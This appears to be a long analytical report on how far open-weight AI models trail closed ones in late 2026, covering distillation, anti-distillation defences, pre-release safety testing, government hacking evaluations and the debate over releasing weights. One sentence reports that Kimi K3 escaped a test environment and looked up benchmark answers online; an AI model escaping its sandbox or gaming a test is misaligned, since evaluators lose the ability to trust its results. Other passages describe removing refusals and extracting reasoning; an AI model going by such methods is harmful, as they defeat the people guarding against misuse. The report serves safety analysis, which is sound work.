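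All these figures understate how far open-weight models trail what closed developers have already built, because they count only models the public can use. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a 114-day delay for Claude Fable 5, assuming Anthropic finished training the related model Mythos in mid-February. Counting from mid-February, not the release date, would raise Ergo's lag from 175 days to 289.

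Some of that increase would cancel out in a fair comparison, since Amazon must also have finished Ergo some time before publishing it. Closed models that are never released are a larger problem. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept its best models private for longer, open-weight models would catch up with the older public ones, and the measured lag would shrink even though the real lag was growing.

### Whether public tests understate the gap

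Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and suggests that their developers may train harder for the public ones. Amazon's results for Ergo and its rivals, which include both kinds of test, only partly support the warning.

| Test | Tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Public | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
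| AutomationBench-AA | Private | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| AI SWE | Private | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

The contrast between DeepSWE and AI SWE fits Epoch's warning. Kimi leads Opus 5.5 by almost 7 points on the public coding test and trails it by almost 27 on the private one. The other two tests show the opposite pattern, with both open-weight models beating both closed ones on private office tasks and falling far behind them on public research tasks. *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) shows a wide gap between Ergo and Opus 5.5 on another public test, the coding test FrontierSWE v2.

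How easily a developer can build practice tasks may therefore matter more than whether the test is secret. Simulated office software is fairly easy to copy, so a model can get a lot of relevant practice without seeing the private tasks. Research projects and work on a company's own code are harder to imitate. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because developers can build training tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark.

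An open model can trail by many points but only a few months. On AI SWE, Kimi beats GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April 2026. The first closed model to reach Kimi's score probably appeared after that date, so Kimi was probably less than six and a half months behind at release. Closed models improved so much on this kind of work in 2026 that a few months made a difference of tens of points.

Results for other skills also suggest a lag longer than the four-month average. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a test made up of detailed questions about a body of code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 30.0, while Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5, released only six days later, scored 20.5 in the same harness. But not every closed model did well, as Gemini 3.1 Pro scored just 13.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly and six to seven months for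 hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute puts the lag for hacking at four to seven months.

A buyer can reasonably estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months on common coding and office work, but six or seven months is a safer estimate for unfamiliar or specialised tasks.

### Why Chinese developers stay close

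Chinese developers have kept up with far less computation. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, to train GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 2 points lower on Epoch's index. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, but even if it were three times too high, OpenAI would still have used nearly four times as many operations as Moonshot.

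Developing a new kind of model costs less for followers than for the first company to build one, because the first company has to pay for the ideas that fail, and followers already know that the goal is possible and roughly what the result looks like. OpenAI didn't publish how it built o1, but by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer.

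Chinese developers also learn from one another's releases, because they publish their designs along with the weights. For example, Moonshot described Kimi K3's new attention layers on its model card, and any rival can examine or reuse them. Developers also learn from outside researchers. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, 凤凰网 reports. Much of what those papers find about Qwen or DeepSeek models is directly useful to Alibaba and DeepSeek.

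Post-training computation has become another way for open-weight developers to catch up. Moonshot used it to get from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro without training a new base model, and its lag at release fell from 95 days to 64. A company with a good base model can repeat this every few months, which helps it keep pace with Anthropic and OpenAI. Together, those two companies have released a new model every 51 days on average since agents became their main product.

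### The distillation dispute

American officials emphasise a different explanation, distillation. A company that distils a rival's closed model sends it large numbers of prompts, keeps the best answers and trains its own model on them. The most useful outputs are reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem, because they show the steps as well as the result.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters'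 *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The public evidence is inconclusive but fits the second view better. Distillation clearly works, as Alibaba's Qwen3 experiment showed. But Alibaba owned the teacher model and could use the probabilities it assigned to every possible next token. A company that distils a rival's model through an API usually gets only text, so it gets less information from each answer.

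Distillation is also unlikely to explain all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's progress, because Moonshot announced the model just 52 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high. That left very little time to collect Fable 5.1's outputs, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have distilled earlier closed models, but those scored lower, so it would have needed other methods to make up the difference.

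Access to a stronger model's outputs doesn't by itself put an open-weight model ahead. OpenAI was free to train gpt-oss-120b on the outputs of its own closed models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B came out eleven days earlier, in July 2025, and took almost the same amount of computation to train, but it scored 5 points higher on Epoch's index. The comparison is weak because the scores' margins of error overlap and gpt-oss-120b is half the size.

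### Why companies give the weights away

Open-weight models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla. Publishing the weights makes it hard to charge much, since any host can offer the same model for less. DeepSeek still raised its list prices for output 2.3- to 4.6-fold in August 2026, the first increase by an open-weight developer in Mozilla's records.

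A company that is a few months behind may do worse by keeping its model closed. Customers have little reason to pay for a closed model that is weaker than Claude or GPT, especially from a developer they don't know. An open-weight model can win users because they can run it themselves, adapt it and pay less. On DeepSWE, GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. Open weights also let Western companies use a Chinese model without sending their data to China. Moonshot hopes to earn a share of the large hosts' revenue through its licence.

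Companies that sell something other than models have a simpler motive. NVIDIA profits when more people run AI on its chips, whoever built the model. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection, the developer of Beam, and in October it was considering investing more or hiring the core team, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Amazon earns money if Ergo's users rent its servers.

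These motives weaken as a developer approaches the frontier, because a model that matches the best closed ones could earn more if it stayed closed. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its largest Qwen4 model. If Moonshot had done the same with K3.1 Pro, the open-weight lag on 3 December would have been more than 93 days and at most Ergo's 177. Chinese developers would still have been able to build the same models.

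### What would widen or close the gap

If closed models improved faster, the same lag would mean a wider gap in capability. At the current rate Mozilla reports, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can. If the length of tasks closed models can handle doubled every three months instead, the same lag would mean tasks almost 2.8 times as long.

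Access to chips matters because the methods that brought Kimi K3.1 Pro close to the frontier need a lot of computation. US export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and looser limits would let them train larger models and do more reinforcement learning. It is hard to tell how much these companies depend on American hardware, because about half of the leading models on Hugging Face, counting all countries, have no published information on the chips used to train them. NVIDIA's chips account for 41.6% of all the leading models, or roughly four-fifths of those with published information.

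Limits on chips and limits on distillation reinforce each other. Distillation can make up for some of the computation a developer lacks, so tighter chip controls make it more attractive. If closed developers blocked distillation, their Chinese rivals would need more chips to make the same progress.

Anthropic added new defences against distillation in October 2026. Zhou describes several of them:

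- Users can no longer edit the earlier turns of a conversation, which had been a way to extract reasoning.
- Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
- A two-stage detector looks for bulk extraction, with a false-positive rate that Anthropic puts below 0.1%.
- Suspected accounts face lower limits, charges for some requests that return nothing useful, and bans.

Anthropic says these measures cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders can extract by 90 to 99%, and that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also admits that the measures reduce its revenue and may disrupt legitimate users. The reduction applies only to Claude, and Anthropic argues that distillers will move to less protected services unless other American developers and cloud companies adopt similar defences. Even if they did, Chinese developers would keep whatever they had already collected, and could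 train on the outputs of any open-weight model whose licence allows it.

The new defences should make it easier to tell how much distillation helps Chinese models keep up. Moonshot had probably finished most of K3.1 Pro's training before they took effect, so the model's short lag isn't evidence that they failed. If distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close, and OpenAI and Google introduce similar protections, the lag should lengthen noticeably for models trained in 2027. If it stays near three months despite those protections, research and post-training are probably the main reasons.

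## How to test whether a model is safe to release

Because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, an open-weight developer has to finish testing before release, and has to consider what other people could turn the model into. A sensible order of work is:

1. Name the severe harms. Most developers include help with biological or chemical weapons and help with cyberattacks.
2. Set thresholds before seeing any results, so that nobody can explain away a bad score in launch week.
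3. Test the model as released, with its refusals in place.
4. Test what a determined user could make of it, without the refusals and with better tools and further training.
5. Compare the results with what people can already do using other models, search engines and textbooks.
6. Decide, publish the evidence, and start again for the next version.

People disagree mostly about how hard the tester should try to make the model dangerous, and about what to compare it with.

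### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, search engines and other tools already allow. Under its framework, an assessor identifies the threat, describes the risks and defences that exist without the model, gives evidence of the added risk, judges how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. The paper applies this framework to earlier studies of misuse, from phishing to bioweapons, and concludes that the research was too incomplete to establish the marginal risk.

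It is hard to judge a model's safety without comparing it with models already released, because any model that can explain a biology textbook looks dangerous when judged alone. But this method has a weakness when many developers use it in turn, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while the best earlier open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 24.4%. Under a rule that allowed increases of up to 10 points, K3 would have passed. Seven increases of the same size would take open-weight models from GLM-5.2's score past the 76.2% average of leading US models, and each would pass. A fixed threshold, or a baseline frozen at some past date, would detect the cumulative increase.

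The answer also depends on the baseline. A new open-weight model may add a lot compared with other open-weight models but nothing compared with the best closed ones. Developers of closed models can monitor users and block requests, though, so a fair comparison would use what the public can actually get from those models.

A third problem is that a comparison made on release day goes out of date. The weights stay available while tools and training methods improve, so a model can become more useful to an attacker years after its developer tested it.

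### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to measure what a determined user could do with a model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

The threshold came from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had updated four months earlier. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. It counts as High in hacking if, for example, it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The altered gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below High in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1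 and Kimi K2. Outside experts reviewed the method, and OpenAI released the unaltered model.

This was a demanding test, because few people who mean harm could train a model as well as OpenAI can. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and in only two areas. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later partly checked the hacking results when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking alongside other models.

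| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |

On both hacking tests, gpt-oss scored well below GPT-5, as OpenAI's study would suggest, but above both DeepSeek models. Its release therefore probably did increase the hacking capability that was openly available, though Kimi K2 Thinking outscored it on one of the tests within months.

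The Kimi models show roughly how much improvement from further training a worst-case study might need to cover. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, and it scored 81% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, up from K3's 33.3%. In principle, anyone with enough computing power could have done similar training on the published K3 weights. Hardly anyone has that much, but a rival developer or a government might.

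### What other developers published

Meta says that it tested Muse Spark Open under its Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks, and that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It also reports "strong safeguards" in every risk category it measured. Meta gave no thresholds or scores in the announcement. It left the detailed results to the model card and promised a full evaluation report later. Strong safeguards are good evidence about the model that Meta shipped, but much weaker evidence about a copy that someone has altered. Meta did not say in the announcement whether it had tested any altered copies.

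Moonshot was more specific about K3.1 Pro, saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's internal test. Moonshot gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint, and counted a task as solved if the model took control of the program within three attempts. The company concluded that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

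That argument measures marginal risk against closed models, which is a permissive baseline. A developer could follow it and still publish each new level of hacking ability a few months after it first appeared. Moonshot's own figures are more reassuring when the baseline is other open-weight models. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) notes that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. That would mean K3.1 Pro added nothing to what a competent attacker could already download. The UK government's results, described below, suggest that it did add something.

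Z.ai warned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability and then delayed the release of its weights by two weeks, which gave defenders some notice. But refusals that Z.ai added in those two weeks don't protect against people who remove them.

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation with its paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about equal to that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much better when combined with the filtering system on DeepSeek's hosted service. People who download the weights don't get that system. The evaluation also mostly measured whether the model would give harmful answers, rather than how much a skilled attacker could achieve with it.

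Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from February 2025, sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Amazon promised to deploy a model that exceeds them only with appropriate safeguards. This promise is hard to keep for an open-weight model, since copies of Ergo without its safeguards were circulating a day after release. The useful test is therefore whether Ergo stays below the thresholds without any safeguards.

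### The government tests of Kimi K3

Two government bodies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July 2026, a week after the model appeared on Moonshot's platform. The weights came out four days later, so the results were available in time to affect the release.

One of the two main tests that CAISI (2026) describes is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code to running code of its own, which would let an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. Because the test has only 41 flaws, K3's true success rate could still be as high as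 about 7%.

The other test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The range, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and its 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six and seven.

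Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete this range in April, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in one of ten, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), which used separate tests, also found closed models ahead, clearly so on the hardest tasks. It found that K3 was weaker in reliability over long operations than in basic security knowledge.

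The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block requests, to measure the most those models could do. Kimi K3 ran with its safeguards on, but they did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The scores compare capability fairly, but they overstate the gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models for an ordinary attacker, who can't switch off OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters so easily.

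Constantin reports that K3 also drew attention in August for escaping from a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online. Copied answers can make a model look more dangerous than it is, so safety testers need to cut the model off from the internet or read its logs closely.

### The lag in hacking ability

In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It based the estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro, matching each with the closed model whose results were most similar.

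The first part of the comparison uses 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones that need ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, one of the ranges, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models even when it came out. AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few ranges.

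The lag had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. They were also much cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at the developers' list prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude, which partly makes up for a lower success rate if V4 Pro can complete the attack at all.

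### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

On 8 December 2026, AISI reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a tightly restricted model from June (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The test used three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes how AISI tested the two models. Both used the same harness and tools and had no internet access. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards and ran Kimi as released, through an API. One test network, "Doing Life", is a small company network that follows basic security guidance and has antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside this network, but in the advanced version it starts outside, with no passwords and only a vulnerable website to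 attack. Another test network, "Zero Energy", is well secured and has no deliberate weaknesses.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, average step reached (of 23) | 20 | 19 |
| Doing Life, full successes | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced, full successes | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, full successes | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi did not refuse any task, and AISI did not have to modify it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. If failed attempts cost about the same, an attacker with Kimi's 30% success rate on Doing Life would spend about $140 per success.

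The July and December results don't show that Chinese models caught up completely within five months, because AISI and CAISI compared K3 with the newest US models in July, while AISI compared K3.1 Pro with a model from June. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Mythos 5, which is within AISI's earlier estimate of the lag. Closed models had also improved in the meantime. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat Zero Energy, and Faisal adds that they did so in every run they completed.

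The models that anyone can download have nevertheless become much more capable. Doing Life seems close to the "reasonably well-defended" target in OpenAI's definition of High, so K3.1 Pro may already exceed the threshold that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027. If that is right, people will be able to download a model that can break into a network like Zero Energy.

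None of the ranges had human defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. A real security team might notice an intruder long before step 20. AISI also didn't test exploit development this time, which was the skill Kimi K3 had done worst on in July.

The timing was worse than in July. AISI published these results 34 days after Moonshot released the weights, too late for Moonshot to use them when deciding whether to release the model.

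### What ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts against two in ten is no evidence that Kimi is better at hacking. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, their totals would still differ in about four out of five such tests. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The finding that the models are "comparable" rests more on the average number of steps, because failed attempts count toward that too. Even then, AISI can't rule out a modest difference.

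Ten attempts per model are enough to reveal a large difference. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 succeeded once and the best closed model seven times. If the two were equally good, a split that uneven would happen about one time in fifty.

A model that scores zero in a small number of attempts may still be able to do the task. A model that succeeds one time in five will fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time, and twelve in a row about 7% of the time. Kimi's failure on Zero Energy is therefore consistent with a success rate of up to about 22%. However, Faisal reports that neither model built a full attack chain in any attempt, which makes a rate that high less likely.

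An attacker who can try again needs only one success, so for safety it matters more whether a model can succeed at all than how often it does. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts against networks like Doing Life would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the earlier failures. Testers should therefore report the average success rate, the chance of at least one success in a given number of attempts, and the cost.

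### Biology

The evidence on biological risk is thinner, and the best of it comes from studies of people rather than benchmarks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the other only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

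The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even this could be chance. Across all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely but can't exclude a doubling. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in full completion from 5% to 10%.

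The result is also limited to older models. By general measures, the best open-weight models of late 2026 are well ahead of anything the participants could have used. They may explain laboratory work better or recognise a mistake from a photograph, but we can't tell from the trial how much difference that would make. We also can't tell how much models would help experts, who already know the techniques but might benefit from help with planning.

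No one appears to have published a trial of this kind with a recent open-weight model. AISI warns that its July results cover only hacking and support no conclusions about other capabilities. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss did cover biology, but it measured how well a model performs on tests, and Hong and colleagues found that good test results don't necessarily translate into success in the laboratory. The most useful next study would repeat the laboratory trial using a current open-weight model with its refusals removed, since that is what a determined user would have.

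### Safeguards built into the weights

Researchers have had limited success training refusals that users with the weights can't easily remove. Qi and colleagues found that testers can easily overestimate how well these defences hold up (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024).

The more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about those threats and no worse on unrelated subjects. Further training on the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, did not restore the knowledge. Earlier safeguards had mostly failed within a few dozen steps.

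However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers included it in the prompt. This is a large gap in the protection, because a model with a search tool can often find information itself. Filtering therefore helps most with knowledge that is hard to find. The result also may not hold for a model 400 times larger, which might work out more of the missing information.

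OpenAI had already filtered some hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss. Anthropic tried a similar method in August 2025 and reported a smaller effect, with accuracy above random guessing on questions about weapons falling by about a third.

Moonshot's work on K3.1 Pro is the most important later test, because it involved hacking and a model near the frontier. The company noticed that hacking ability rose steadily during the extra training. Maier reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks. The released version solved 81.0% of the tasks in the internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the security material and tasks left in.

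The true effect could be larger or smaller than those 9.5 points, because the test probably has only 21 tasks. All four scores that Moonshot published for it match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (19, 18, 17 and 7). If the test does have 21 tasks, the filtered model scored only two tasks lower, which could easily be chance. Moonshot could measure the effect more precisely by running both versions on a few hundred tasks.

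Even if the effect is real, filtering did much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because a model that programs well can work out much of how to break software, but it can't work out an obscure fact about a pathogen. K3.1 Pro solved ten more tasks than K3 despite the filtering. Removing hacking ability this way might also mean removing much of the model's coding ability, and few customers would want such a model.

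Filtering is therefore a reasonable precaution for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most users don't need it. At best, it slightly reduces the risk of hacking, so when setting a threshold, the developer should assume that attackers will have the model's full coding ability.

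## The case for and against releasing powerful models

People who accept the same safety results still disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of models that could help someone break into a company's network or make a pathogen. Almost all of them want weaker models to be open.

### Who holds which position

Supporters of wide release think AI becomes safer as more people get access to it. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told his staff that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*. TechNode (2026) reports that he also made "extreme safety governance" one of the company's four technical priorities.

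The broadest statement of this view is Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026). Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that it had 235 corporate signatories by early August, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, as a later addition, OpenAI. Google also signed, but Anthropic did not. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but ask governments to avoid "premature restrictions".

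In a statement that Anthropic published a few days after the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes requiring developers to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says the company has never advocated a ban. He doesn't say what should happen to a model that fails, but the tests would achieve little if its developer could publish it anyway. OpenAI and Meta have already applied their own danger thresholds to gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open.

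Thinking Machines Lab favours staged release. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes several kinds of access that a developer can grant before publishing:

- Selected defenders use the model through an API to find and fix weaknesses in their systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it on the developer's servers to build protective tools.
- Vetted safety researchers study its internal workings.
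- The public uses a monitored version, which shows how people try to misuse it.

The company would widen access only when the evidence supports it, and might never publish a particular model's weights. It admits it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify each step.

These positions overlap in practice. Tang's own company gave selected security partners two weeks of access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic instead require registration for their strongest hacking models, with no end date.

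Most participants also have money at stake. Z.ai's models spread around the world because they were free, NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) accuses Anthropic of using the dispute over distillation to get rid of Chinese competitors. Amodei replies that a ban would protect American AI companies but would not address his main security concerns.

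### The arguments for release

Open weights have allowed safety research that nobody could have done through an API. Researchers used them to discover that optimised text can get past a model's refusals, that removing a single direction in its internal activity can switch the refusals off, and that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. AISI also needs access to weights for some of its research.

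But those three findings date from 2023 and 2024, when open models were far weaker than today's, so a danger threshold would probably not have prevented them. Lambert doesn't expect open models to ever catch up with closed ones, yet he calls them the engine of the next ten years of AI research, according to Turing Post. If he is right, most of the research benefit doesn't depend on publishing the most powerful models. Vetted researchers could study those models under supervision, although a developer that chooses the researchers may exclude its critics.

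Privacy is a stronger argument for many organisations. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends no patient data to the developer. But the same privacy protects an attacker. Closed services face this conflict too. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg promises an assistant with a private mode that even Meta can't read. Such a mode would give users much of the privacy of open weights, but would also stop Meta from monitoring what they do.

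Supporters also point to lower costs. Mozilla estimates that the lowest price for a model at GPT-4's level fell about 60-fold in 45 months, though competition among closed developers contributed. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that at Vercel, which routes requests to many models, the open-weight share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. But open models aren't cheap for everyone. In a Mozilla and SlashData survey, 27% of developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a major challenge, more than any other challenge. Developers also got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

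Most paid AI work is routine, so a limit on only the most dangerous models would at first leave most of these savings intact. The limit would become more expensive over time if its threshold stayed fixed. In July, Lambert feared that the US government would block open models clearly stronger than GLM-5.2. Such a rule would now cover Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, which companies use for ordinary programming.

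Finally, open weights protect users from being cut off by a foreign supplier or its government. This concern became more practical in 2026, when OpenAI limited early access to GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. But downloading a model only protects access to that version. Lambert himself says that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve, and whoever trains the next one can decide not to publish it. A Swiss public consortium avoided this problem by training a national model on public supercomputers, but few countries could train a model as strong as Kimi this way.

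### The arguments for withholding

The most basic objection to releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't recall them. Lambert replies that closed models leak as well. Outsiders gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos while it was in a very limited private test, and people regularly get around the safeguards on APIs.

This is a fair criticism of closed developers' security, but a developer can lock intruders out of an API once it notices them. Only theft of the weights would be as permanent as publishing them, and the remedy for that is better security.

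Open-weight developers also can't monitor what people do with downloaded copies. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, who says criminals can download GLM-5.2 and use it to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. Many already had access to AI through malicious models, stolen API keys or tricks for bypassing safeguards that they bought from other criminals, but downloading a model removes that cost and a chance of getting caught.

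Users can also remove a model's refusals. Thinking Machines accepts this, and before it released its Inkling models, it fine-tuned copies to comply with harmful requests. In its tests, these copies were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. Amodei hopes training methods that make open models safer will provide a more lasting solution, and cites joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. So far, the evidence that such methods work is stronger for biology than for hacking.

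The last argument is that potential harm grows with capability, so the good record of earlier releases is little reason to expect the next one to be safe. Sceptics reply that the warnings have been exaggerated. They note that, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests but no catastrophe followed its launch. That is weak evidence about open weights, because GPT-5.5 is a closed model whose developer can block requests and ban users. Kimi K3.1 Pro will be a better test because its weights are public, but they were released only on 4 November 2026, too recently to draw a conclusion.

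### Whether a delay of months is enough

Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so defenders get some time even if nobody deliberately delays a release. AISI describes this lag as a window in which organisations with access to the best closed models can prepare. The developer of an open-weight model can extend this window by holding back the weights.

Z.ai's two-week delay was short compared with the 90 days that security researchers commonly give a software maker to fix a flaw before they publish it. Axios reports that Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Even if Z.ai had reported many of them earlier, the maintainers of the affected software could hardly fix the rest in two weeks, and users would still have to install the fixes.

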